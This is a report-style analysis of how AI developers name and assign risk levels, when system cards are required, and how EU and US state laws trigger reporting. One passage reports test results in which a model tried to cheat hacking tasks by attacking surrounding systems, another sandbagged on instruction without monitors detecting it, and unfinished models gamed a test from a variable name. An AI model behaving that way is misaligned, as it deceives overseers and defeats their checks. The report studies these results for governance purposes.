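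Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses Critical Capability Levels. It looks for the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. Version 3.0 of its framework has levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment.

The thresholds for biological weapons are the easiest to compare, because most developers have one. The table uses the definitions that METR collected, with Anthropic's 2025 wording, and adds Microsoft because its four levels have familiar names:

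| Threshold | Who gets help | What the model helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain weapons, and deploy them |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | Groups with low to medium resources | Cause more expected harm, on a severe scale, in set scenarios |
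| Microsoft High | People with medium skill, or experts | Develop and deliver a known threat (medium skill) or a novel one (experts) |
| Microsoft Critical | People with low skill, or experts | Develop and deliver a known threat (low skill) or develop a highly dangerous novel one (experts) |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or make a threat without human help |
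| Anthropic CBRN-4 | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Develop weapons substantially better or faster |

The same word can refer to quite different dangers. A model that substantially helped people with little training make and deliver a known pathogen would reach High at OpenAI but could reach Critical at Microsoft. Google DeepMind uses "Critical" in the name of every threshold, including one that resembles OpenAI's High.

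Even definitions that look alike differ in ways that could affect a decision. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the people a model might help by their skills, while Google DeepMind describes them by their resources, and a well-funded group may still lack a virologist. OpenAI's High level requires only that the model help create a threat, whereas Anthropic's CBRN-3 also requires that it help deploy one. A model that helped only with laboratory work might therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

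The developers also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps people. OpenAI compares the model with the tools people had in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. These baselines are fairly similar, and both are more cautious than using today's chatbots. A developer that compared each new model with existing chatbots could find that it added little, even as the total danger grew.

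Some dangers have a risk level at one company but not at another. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI handles persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework. The lack of a High rating for persuasion therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI tested a model and found it safe. Definitions can also differ within a company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated under EU law, may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework.

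Policies change too. Anthropic lists versions 3.0 to 3.3 of its policy as taking effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, and version 3.4 on 8 July. Like a model alias, a threshold named without a policy version may mean something different now than it did at the time of the test.

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, still using essentially the 2025 definition.

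### Levels mostly describe the model without its safeguards

Google DeepMind's definition covers what a model could do "absent mitigation measures". OpenAI reaches a similar result by testing at the most capable settings and, where necessary, using a version of the model that almost never refuses.

This is the right way to measure capability, and it prevents a developer from rating a dangerous model Low because it has a weak filter. But it leaves out much of what determines the danger to the public.

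OpenAI rated Astra a level above GPT-5.6 Sol in cybersecurity, but Astra behaved more safely in two sets of tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests with jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. In another set of tests, OpenAI turned off the production safeguards and gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks, on which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding computer systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

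OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model has better control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test deliberately, the monitors did not detect it. The "Critical" level does not reflect Astra's better refusals or the greater difficulty of monitoring it.

A level doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of protection either. Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Two OpenAI models could therefore both be rated High but have different safeguards because a competitor released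 such a model in between.

### A precautionary High and a measured High

Developers often assign a risk level because they can't rule it out. In one passage of Astra's system card, OpenAI says the model reaches High in biology and chemistry. In a more detailed passage, OpenAI says it is treating Astra as High as a precaution, and that further laboratory studies may change the conclusion.

The results explain the caution. OpenAI used the same four tests and thresholds as for GPT-5.6:

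| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two of the four thresholds on its ordinary scores and three once OpenAI counted refusals as correct. The practical knowledge test has only 60 questions, and the adjustment raised Astra's score from 38 to 54. Astra may have known the answers to some of the questions it refused and not others, so its true score is probably in between. Two of the three tests that Astra passed are the ones OpenAI already suspected were too easy.

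A risk level based on test results can also rest on weak evidence. To check whether Astra reached the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four tests of biological design, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. On one, which involves predicting how small changes affect a protein, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary, and it based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It retired an older test after some unfinished versions of the model inferred from a variable's name that each question had only one right answer.

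OpenAI first assessed Astra's hacking ability as a precaution, then based its assessment on measurement less than a month later. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI said it believed Astra met it.

The evidence had become much stronger. OpenAI worried that Astra had scored perfectly on ExploitBench because it had seen the flaws or their solutions in training, so it built a new set of 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better than Sol on this set and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Working with experts, OpenAI also found that Astra could take over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a single file. The model also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary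 account full control.

Precaution changes what a reader can infer from the label. Suppose a developer has ten models, two of which are dangerous, but tests prove the danger of only one. Of the eight harmless models, the tests clear three and leave five uncertain.

| Rule for assigning High | Models rated High | Chance that a High model is dangerous | Chance that a model below High is dangerous |
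|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The tests must prove it | 1 | 100% | 11% |
| The tests cannot rule it out | 7 | 29% | 0% |

Under the precautionary rule, a rating below High is reassuring, but High could mean anything from a clear danger to an unanswered question. Under the stricter rule, a High rating is alarming, but one dangerous model is rated below High. Precaution is the better choice if missing a danger is much worse than adding an unnecessary safeguard. The developer should still say which rule it used, because High means such different things under the two rules.

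### When nearly every new model is High

Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI was already assuming in December 2025 that new models could pose a high risk. By the following summer, OpenAI had rated all three tiers of GPT-5.6 High in two areas.

A label that nearly every model has can't distinguish them well. The mutual information between danger and a label can't exceed the label's uncertainty. If half of a developer's models are rated High, the label can provide at most one bit of information about danger. If nine out of ten are rated High, the maximum falls to 0.47 bits, and if they all are, it is zero. The label may provide much less than these maximums.

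OpenAI's scale had four levels until 2025, when the company removed Low and Medium because they played no part in its decisions about safeguards. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, accepts that every decent model was at least Medium by then and that people had agreed it was acceptable to release Medium models. But the author found the lower levels useful for thinking about how dangerous different models were. OpenAI's reason makes sense if a level exists only to trigger safeguards, but removing half the scale was a loss for outsiders who want to compare models.

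Models are now reaching the top of the scale as well. OpenAI has no cybersecurity level above Critical, so a model twice as good at hacking as Astra would get the same label. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to define at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for such policies, sets a cybersecurity tier at solving half of the challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. When models pass that tier, a developer could extend the scale by adding tiers at 16 and 32 hours.

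A High rating is still informative in other areas. For example, Astra is below High in AI self-improvement, so a High rating there would distinguish a later model from it.

### Words for the risk that remains

OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* promised to report risk levels both before and after mitigation. A reader could, in principle, see that a model was High risk without safeguards and Medium risk with them.

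The current framework has no level for the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI's staff assess this residual risk in an internal Safeguards Report, and the advisory group decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI used that phrase when it approved Astra for release.

The phrase records a decision to release a model, and outsiders can learn little from it about how the model's remaining risk compares with other models' risk. OpenAI releases a High or Critical model only if it reaches this conclusion, so every such model on sale has passed, and the wording would be the same whether a model passed barely or easily.

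Anthropic uses a graded scale for alignment risk, the risk that a model will cause harm by acting against its developer's intentions. In the Fable 5 system card, it corrected its rating from "low" to "very low". The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk as "low".

Taken literally, the words imply that Opus 5.5 poses more alignment risk than Fable 5, even though Opus is the lower tier. That may be true, but readers can't tell from the words whether the difference is tenfold or too small to matter, and the two models appeared tied until one word was corrected. The ratings would be easier to compare if Anthropic gave a probability range for each phrase and stated what harm the probability referred to.

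### Tiers based on expected harm

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to consider a shared standard. *Risk Tiers*, a June 2025 memo by Caputo, Campos and colleagues, proposes sorting AI systems by expected harm, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Safeguards for each tier would be set in advance, as in nuclear power and aviation.

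In the simplest version, expected cost is the probability of a harm multiplied by its damage. Suppose a model could contribute to two kinds of harm in a year:

| Harm | Probability | Damage | Expected cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| An attack that shuts down a national power grid | 1 in 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million |
| A wave of automated fraud | 1 in 2 | $200 million | $100 million |

The two harms have equal expected costs, so a system based only on expected cost would put them in the same tier. But only the grid attack meets the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's framework, however likely the fraud is.

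Safeguards can change the tier. If a new filter cut the probability of the grid attack by 10%, it would reduce the expected cost by $10 million a year, which a developer could compare with the price of the filter. Under this approach, Fable and Mythos could be in different tiers despite having the same weights, because their users and safeguards differ. The tier would describe residual risk, which current capability levels leave out.

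A society can treat the two harms differently even if their expected damage is equal. People can insure against fraud and recover from it, while a long power cut might kill thousands. Caputo and colleagues suggest plotting likelihood against severity, and think governments and the public should decide which combinations are acceptable. In their example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable.

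The main objection is that nobody can estimate many of these probabilities well. Experts could defend a probability of 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000 for the grid attack, so the expected cost could be anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion. If the boundaries between tiers were at $50 million and $500 million, the same model could belong in any of three tiers, and the developer would have a reason to prefer the lowest estimate. Estimating the probability also requires information that AI companies don't have, such as which criminal groups want to attack a power grid and how skilled they are.

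Caputo and colleagues accept that some estimates have unacceptably large margins of error. In those cases, they would use scenarios instead. Experts would agree on a set of representative disasters and put a system in the top tier if it could lead to a whole scenario, or in a lower tier if it could lead to part of one. If scenarios are impossible too, developers would use capability tiers, much as they do now. Caputo and colleagues also recommend safety margins that grow with the uncertainty and the severity of the tier. In the example, a cautious regulator might classify the grid attack by its upper estimate of $1 billion.

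This answer makes the proposal workable but limits how much would change. The memo describes cybersecurity as a good candidate for numbers, because companies already report incidents and small attacks will probably become common before large ones do. Biological weapons have far less history to learn from, so their tiers might end up based on capability, with the same shortcomings as the current ones. Shared definitions would at least remove the confusion between OpenAI's High and Microsoft's Critical.

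OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later proposed shared thresholds based on capability. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they want developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

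With perplexity, every developer would report a number instead of a word such as "High", but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports serious problems with this measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity also measures general ability, which barely rose when GPT-5.3-Codex reached High in cybersecurity.

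## When a model must have its own safety report

Outsiders can check a risk level only if the developer publishes the tests behind it. No developer writes a full system card for every change, so someone has to decide which releases need one. Before the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, developers mostly decided for themselves, and they sometimes justified the decision with a label they had chosen.

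### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card. "Frontier" usually means the most capable models of the day, but the term has no agreed test.

For *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, CyberScoop asked OpenAI to clarify its policy, and a spokesperson pointed to two documents. One was a 2023 post in which OpenAI said it would prioritise safety testing for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The other, the Preparedness Framework, covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report deals with the risks.

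These rules can lead to different decisions about the same model. Under the 2023 rule, a model needs less scrutiny whenever a competitor releases a better one, even though the model itself is no safer. The framework's thresholds don't depend on what competitors release. GPT-4.1 may well have been far below those thresholds, but without a report, outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's claim that it was.

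GPT-4.1 was more than a minor update. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that, in OpenAI's own testing, it scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. SplxAI, a company that tests AI products for weaknesses, compared the two models as a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules. Over more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI got better results after its staff spent four to five hours rewriting the chatbot's instructions from scratch.

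That test measured how well a chatbot keeps to a customer's rules, so it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 could help anyone build a weapon. But a model can behave quite differently from its predecessor without being at the frontier, and many businesses were likely to switch to GPT-4.1 and keep their old instructions. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, argued that people could reasonably disagree about testing such models, but he objected that OpenAI had not been clear about dropping an earlier commitment to test them.

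OpenAI had used the same label two months earlier for GPT-4.5, which did get a system card. In the original card, OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4.5 as its largest language model but "not a frontier model", because it performed worse than the company's reasoning models on most tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI still ran those tests, rated the model Medium risk overall under the framework of the time, and reported outside work by METR and Apollo Research.

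Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, an article in a newsletter about language models, reports that the updated card at launch no longer contained the sentence. The article argues that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, since the public had never been able to use a bigger one. Fortune (2025) quotes Sam Altman warning that the model "won't crush benchmarks". Whether GPT-4.5 counted as a frontier model therefore depended on whether one looked at its size or its benchmark scores.

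OpenAI published a full system card for GPT-4.5 but none for GPT-4.1, although it called both "not a frontier model" and their scores on Epoch AI's index are almost equal. The label alone therefore can't explain why only GPT-4.5 got a card.

### Experimental releases and Pro modes

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and didn't publish a model card until mid-April, so for about three weeks people were using its most capable model with no published safety results. Google told TechCrunch that it had held the card back because the model was experimental. An experimental label is useful if it warns customers that a model may change or disappear, but it doesn't limit what they can do with the model in the meantime.

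Whether a Pro mode needs its own safety report is harder to decide, because its weights may already have been tested. GPT-5's Pro mode used the same model as `gpt-5-thinking` but ran several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering. OpenAI judged that the safety results for `gpt-5-thinking` were "strong proxies" for Pro and did not rerun those tests, except in biology. There, `gpt-5-thinking` was near the High threshold, and OpenAI thought parallel reasoning might raise the scores.

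How good the proxy is depends on how OpenAI scores the test. Suppose a model solves a hacking puzzle in 10% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 12 succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

OpenAI counted a hacking puzzle as solved by GPT-5 if at least one of its 12 attempts worked, so the base model's score already included much of what parallel attempts could add. On a test that scores a single answer, the base model might get 10%, while a Pro mode that reliably recognised its best attempt could get far more.

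OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together on 5 March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is about the Thinking model. Critics pointed out that OpenAI had advertised Pro's higher scores on ordinary benchmarks without publishing any safety results for it. They suspected that Pro was the best model in the world for some biology and hacking tasks. They did not think it was likely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because OpenAI's classifiers protected it too, but they worried about the precedent and that researchers would underestimate what the best systems could do.

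The critics first treated Pro as a separate, untested model, then corrected themselves when they learned that it was probably the Thinking model with extra software around it. The correction weakens their complaint but doesn't eliminate it, because people use the whole system, and if it can do more than the tested configuration, the published results understate its capabilities. OpenAI may have tested Pro privately, but outsiders had no way to know.

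OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks later, is much clearer. It identifies GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with parallel reasoning, and again treats the base results as generally strong proxies. But OpenAI also tested Pro separately where it judged that parallel reasoning could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. This rule is sensible if readers can see which cases OpenAI chose and why.

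Related models can also share a report. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card that covers GPT-6.1 Terra, and an October update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Anyone who wants Terra's safety tests therefore has to look under Astra, which has a different tier and version number.

Results from one model are a weaker proxy for another with different weights, even a smaller one. In OpenAI's simulated networks, `gpt-5-thinking` could not complete any attack without hints, while `gpt-5-thinking-mini` completed one of the five. OpenAI attributed the difference to how the two models construct their solutions. Neither result was close to High, but a card covering only the larger model would have left out the smaller model's better result.

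### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act decides which models need the most scrutiny mainly by training compute. It counts floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities that pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A common estimate for a standard language model is

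training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation uses only the active parameters.

A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as test results or the number of users. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

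Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the same developer builds from that run is still the same model, whatever it is called. If OpenAI made GPT-5.1 by training GPT-5 further, for example, the two would be one model under EU law. A developer that did a new large pre-training run would have a new model even if it kept the old name.

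The developer's duties last for the model's whole life. Even if years of upgrades count as a single model, the developer has to keep its risk assessment up to date, whether or not the name changes.

When another company makes the changes, the guidelines instead treat that company as the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company can't find out how much compute went into a model with systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

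A third is a high threshold, since until recently post-training typically took only about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training. A company could therefore redo all of a typical chatbot's post-training, perhaps removing its refusals, and remain far below the threshold. The Commission presents the figure as an indication, not a final rule, but it is a poor guide to whether a modification is dangerous.

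The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, ties reporting more closely to what has changed in a model. Signatories must send a Model Report for each model with systemic risk to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. For example, further training, new tools or more computation at use may give them such a reason. If a developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the changed model. Developers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

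The Code asks for less when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. Broadly, the developer has to meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause a disaster.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant quick tests, apart from negligible differences.
- It knows of no other difference, including in safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

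GPT-5.6 Luna is smaller than the flagship, Sol, and scored lower on OpenAI's published hacking tests, but it had fewer layers of filters. Under the Code, OpenAI would have to consider both the scores and the filters before giving Luna lighter treatment.

Most of this information goes to the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of a Model Report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they don't have to publish one for a model that is similarly safe or safer. The EU rules may therefore inform regulators much better but do little for someone who wants to know what "Luna" can do. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026.

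### California, New York and Illinois

California has required a public report since 1 January 2026 under SB 53, which its governor approved on 29 September 2025. The final text, in GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

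A developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model it releases and, in the words of an analysis for the California Legislature, for each "substantially modified version" of an existing one. It must do so before the release or, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), at the same time. According to ZwillGen, another law firm, every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and any part that outside evaluators played. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

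The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers still decide which updates need a report, but they have to publish their criteria first, so outsiders can compare those criteria with what the developers do.

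SB 53 would have changed some of the 2025 cases if the models were above its compute threshold. Under the law, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others, whatever it calls the release. An experimental model open to the public would normally need a report on the first day, unless the developer could show that the main purpose of the release was to develop or evaluate the model. A regulator could also check a developer's claim that a model was "not a frontier model", because the law defines the term partly by compute. OpenAI never disclosed how much compute it used for GPT-4.1, so that model might have been below the threshold and still needed no report.

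New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The act uses the same compute threshold and also requires a transparency report for a new or substantially modified frontier model, so it is unclear in both states which modifications are substantial.

Illinois adds a check that doesn't depend on a release. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the state modelled it on the other two laws. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) describes its main addition, an annual audit of developers' safety practices by an independent third party. Because the audit is annual, a developer can't avoid it by deciding that none of its updates was substantial.

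| Law | Status in December 2026 | What leads to a report or check |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A new or substantially modified frontier model |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | An annual audit or a critical safety incident, among other duties |

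The dates for New York and for the Illinois audits come from Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the state rules. Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* gives the starting date for Illinois. It adds that developers there will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Congress could replace much of this. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. One section would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports, although a sponsor's November summary says more protective state laws would stand. The bill had not passed by the end of November. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and Lau,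 Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say it is unclear what AI policy the new majority will pursue.

### What training compute misses

Compute is a measure of effort, and a developer can get a dangerous model with less effort than before.

One way is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. Suppose the larger model has 500 billion active parameters and took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The developer uses it to write a trillion tokens of training text, then trains a model with 20 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens, including that text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the sum is:

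| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---:|
| Write the training text | 2 × 500 billion × 1 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Train the small model | 6 × 20 billion × 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |

The EU counts computation used to make synthetic training data, so it would count both steps. The total is still less than a quarter of the EU threshold and about a fiftieth of California's. The small model could have learned much of the large model's skill at hacking, for example. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Luna with less than 10²⁶ operations, California's law wouldn't require a report on it, even though OpenAI rates it High in two areas.

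New York's legislature tried to deal with this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

The laws do count post-training compute, but they give every operation the same weight. Interconnects estimates that GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, which took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. That would put GPT-4.5 close to California's threshold. If Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, California might have required a report on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called "not a frontier model", but not on GPT-5, its more capable successor.

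Compute used to run a model doesn't count towards the thresholds, even though GPT-5.6 Sol became clearly better at hacking when it had more time per attempt. A Pro mode can also improve a model's performance without adding to its training compute.

Legislators still had good reasons to choose compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and so know which duties will apply. Two people who calculate the compute for the same training run should get nearly the same answer, whereas a capability score depends on the tests, the prompts and the time allowed. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out most universities and small companies. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 says the bill targets the largest developers of the most powerful models, which use an "extraordinarily high amount of compute power".

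California's legislators knew that the threshold would miss some models. They found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The state's Department of Technology must start reviewing the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*).

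The department can only recommend changes to the definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the state's attorney general rewrite them, but the final law leaves that to the legislature. The EU can respond faster because the Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation and designate individual models below it.

A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable first filter for which companies and models regulators should look at. It's a poor way to decide whether an update needs new tests, since an update can matter a great deal and use almost no compute. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument supports requiring reports better than it supports using a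 fixed compute threshold to decide who must write them.

### Three triggers based on behaviour

Abraham and Bucknall, who found in their scorecard that no developer lets outsiders match a test to the model in use, propose to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough change in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full |
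| Drift | A measurable change in answers to a large set of prompts while the name stays the same | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a system prompt, classifier, search system, routing rule, tool, tokenizer or limit on computation at use | Record and disclose the change within a set time |

To detect drift, a developer could turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then check whether the overall pattern of these lists has changed. It could also count how often the model follows a required format. Neither method measures whether the model has become more dangerous, so drift leads only to new documentation.

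The proposal's main strength is that the amount of work depends on what has changed. GPT-4.1 would have met the capability trigger if its large gain in programming exceeded the chosen threshold, and calling it "not a frontier model" would not have exempted it. A Pro mode changes how much computation a model uses when it runs, so OpenAI would have had to disclose it as a component change. It would have had to run full tests only if the mode raised the scores enough.

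Abraham and Bucknall call their proposed thresholds illustrative and accept that someone has to make value judgments about which behaviours matter. A five-point gain might be unimportant on a programming test but important on a test of planning a biological attack. They also accept that developers could train models to do well on the fixed prompts.

The link to EU law also needs work. Abraham and Bucknall want the capability trigger to lead to a new evaluation under Article 55 of the AI Act, which suits models with systemic risk. They also suggest reconsidering the model's status under Article 25, but that article mainly determines who is responsible for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The triggers would fit better in the Commission's guidance on modified general-purpose models.

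Component disclosures could also become too numerous. A developer might adjust its system prompt or routing every few days, and readers would struggle to find the one important change among dozens. A detailed public description of a new classifier could also help attackers. Developers could reduce both problems by publishing a short entry for each change and giving regulators the details.

### A new classifier on the same weights

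A developer can replace the classifier that blocks requests for help with hacking without changing the model's weights, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. Suppose 1,000 forbidden requests arrive each day and the old classifier stops 90% of them, letting 100 through. A stricter classifier that stops 99% would let 10 through, and a looser one that stops 80% would let 200 through. The model's capability is the same in each case, but 20 times as many dangerous requests reach it with the looser classifier as with the stricter one.

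| Rule | Stricter classifier | Looser classifier |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Same model; existing duties continue | Same model; existing duties continue |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably no immediate update | Update the Model Report before release if the change undermines the case for safety |
| California and New York | New report only if the change counts as a substantial modification | The same |
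| Illinois | Auditors could examine the change from 2028 | The same |
| Abraham and Bucknall's proposal | Disclose it; full evaluation if refusals change significantly | The same |

This change does not trigger the compute thresholds, because it adds nothing to the model's own training compute. A company that hosts someone else's model also doesn't become a provider under the Commission's one-third rule by installing the classifier, because installing it uses none of the compute that the rule counts.

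The answer is least certain in California. A developer could say that it hasn't modified the model, since the classifier is separate software. But SB 53 defines an AI model as a kind of "system", so a critic could reply that the classifier is part of that system. In practice, the outcome depends on the criteria in the developer's own framework. If those criteria cover only training, the developer could halve its protection against hackers without publishing a new report.

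Of these rules, only Abraham and Bucknall's proposal would always make the change public. They list an undisclosed change of classifier as an example of a silent update. Their capability trigger is less satisfactory because it responds to any significant change in refusals. If the safety prompts go through the classifier, a developer would have to evaluate the whole model again after making the classifier much stricter, just as it would after making it much looser. That could delay urgent repairs.

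The Code of Practice handles this better because its test is whether the case for safety still holds. Rules could combine the two approaches by requiring the developer to disclose every new classifier but to repeat the full evaluation only if dangerous requests get through more often.

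## Disclosure rules that would make a label informative

If a law requires a report for every new model but lets developers decide what goes into it, outsiders may still learn little. Economists have studied the same problem in the cases of salesmen, job applicants and food manufacturers. In their models, how much people learn from a label depends largely on whether anyone can check it.

### Labels that cost nothing

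*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender who advises a receiver, whose decision affects them both. Economists call the sender's messages "cheap talk" if they are free to send and nobody can verify them. Tier names are close to cheap talk, because OpenAI can call a model "mini" for free and no outsider can prove the name wrong.

If every developer wants the public to think its model is safe, and can call it safe without effort or penalty, then developers of both safe and dangerous models will do so. *Signaling Games* (2007), a survey of signaling models in game theory, gives the general rule that such claims, known as cheap talk, can't inform anyone when every type of sender wants the same response.

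Sobel and Crawford were more interested in senders and receivers who partly agree. Suppose a model's safety lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Readers want an accurate estimate. Each developer wants them to overestimate its model's safety by 0.1 but no more, because a larger exaggeration would cause trouble after an incident. Exact reports don't work, because a developer at 0.4 would report 0.5 and readers would stop believing the numbers. A label with two classes does work:

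| Label | True safety | Readers' estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Less safe | 0 to 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Safer | 0.3 to 1 | 0.65 |

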